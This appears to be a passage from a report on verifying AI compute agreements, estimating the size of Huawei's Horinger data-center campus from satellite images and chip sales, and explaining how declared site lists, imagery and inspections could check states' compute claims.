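Dates for the later buildings are less exact. An image from March 2026 shows a crane still standing over the second to open, and one from 12 May, 68 days later, shows its fans turning, so it reached full operation sometime between the two. For the third, 98 days passed between the last image of it under construction and the first of it running. Either gap is long enough for a cluster to run for weeks before anyone outside could confirm it.

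The cooling equipment shows a building's capacity but not how much of it is in use. The researchers therefore multiplied the 286-megawatt capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding district, to get about 217 megawatts. If Huawei's buildings are fuller or emptier than the district average, the estimate is wrong by the same proportion.

Cottier and Bye estimate that the three running buildings at Horinger hold 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The whole range is far below the 1.1 million at Colossus 2, so we can be confident that Horinger is much smaller. But the range is too wide to confirm or refute a Chinese declaration of, for example, 60,000 or 110,000.

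The same study covered China's main data-center regions and found that, of the sites reviewed, only Wuhu and one at Ulanqab were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The revised estimate for Wuhu is well below Horinger's, which suggests that even the ranking of the largest Chinese sites is uncertain.

### Chip records as a second check

Every large cluster needs chips from one of a few companies, so production and sales figures put an upper limit on how much computing power could exist outside the known sites. Cottier and Bye used sales figures to check their estimate for the Horinger campus. The estimate implied that the campus had used 11% of the roughly 907,000 Ascend 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. A share of 80% would have made the estimate hard to believe.

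The same figures limit how large any Huawei site could have been. At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, all 907,000 chips would total about 690,000 H100-equivalents, so even a secret cluster containing every 910C could not have matched Colossus 2.

Production can also limit future growth. Huawei has too little high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its chip output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's. But that much memory could supply a cluster large enough to break the limits in the draft treaty.

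Sales totals are much less useful for finding one missing site. A cluster of 100,000 H100s was less than 0.7% of the world's total in January 2026, and that total comes from financial reports and analysts' estimates, whose errors are surely larger than that. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for chip ownership explains that Nvidia has disclosed only that its top four or five customers provide about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch divides that revenue among companies using analysts' figures, then adjusts for each company's spending. This gives an estimate of how many chips Microsoft or Meta owns but doesn't show which buildings they are in.

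Smuggling and resale weaken the check further, because a sales record usually ends with the first buyer. China's unexplained server imports from Malaysia are an example. Unlike aggregate sales figures, a record of every later transfer, with serial numbers, would show each chip's last recorded holder.

Researchers have a reasonably good idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but not of how much computing power its companies rent abroad, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that governments need something like banks' customer checks. A list of data centers would include the rented machines if their host country declared them, but it would not identify their users.

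### Checking a declaration against outside evidence

Declarations would make observation cheaper and more precise, because observers would know which locations to photograph. Commercial satellite images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the Abilene site covers about 3.5 square kilometers. At $500 per square kilometer, monthly images of 96 sites that size would cost about $2 million a year. An inspectorate could easily afford to close the gaps of two or three months in the public record.

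A declaration also gives inspectors a figure to check against estimates from images. Suppose a state declared that Colossus 1 had 139 megawatts of IT power in September 2024. If image-based estimates can be off by a factor of 1.4, any estimate between about 100 and 195 megawatts would be consistent with the declaration. An estimate of 400 megawatts would justify a visit. But an undeclared extra hall of 25,000 chips, using 35 megawatts, would fall within the margin of error, so inspectors would still have to go inside to count the chips.

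Dates and construction stages are easier to check than chips. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that crews had not yet finished the foundations in an image from 3 April, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but the discrepancy could be found only because the company had made the announcement. Khazna had also moved its expected finish from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026, a date that fits the images much better.

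An observer may also find a building that isn't on the list. Under an annual schedule, it could take fifteen months for the omission to become clear evidence of a violation. Quarterly reports filed within 30 days would cut that to about four months.
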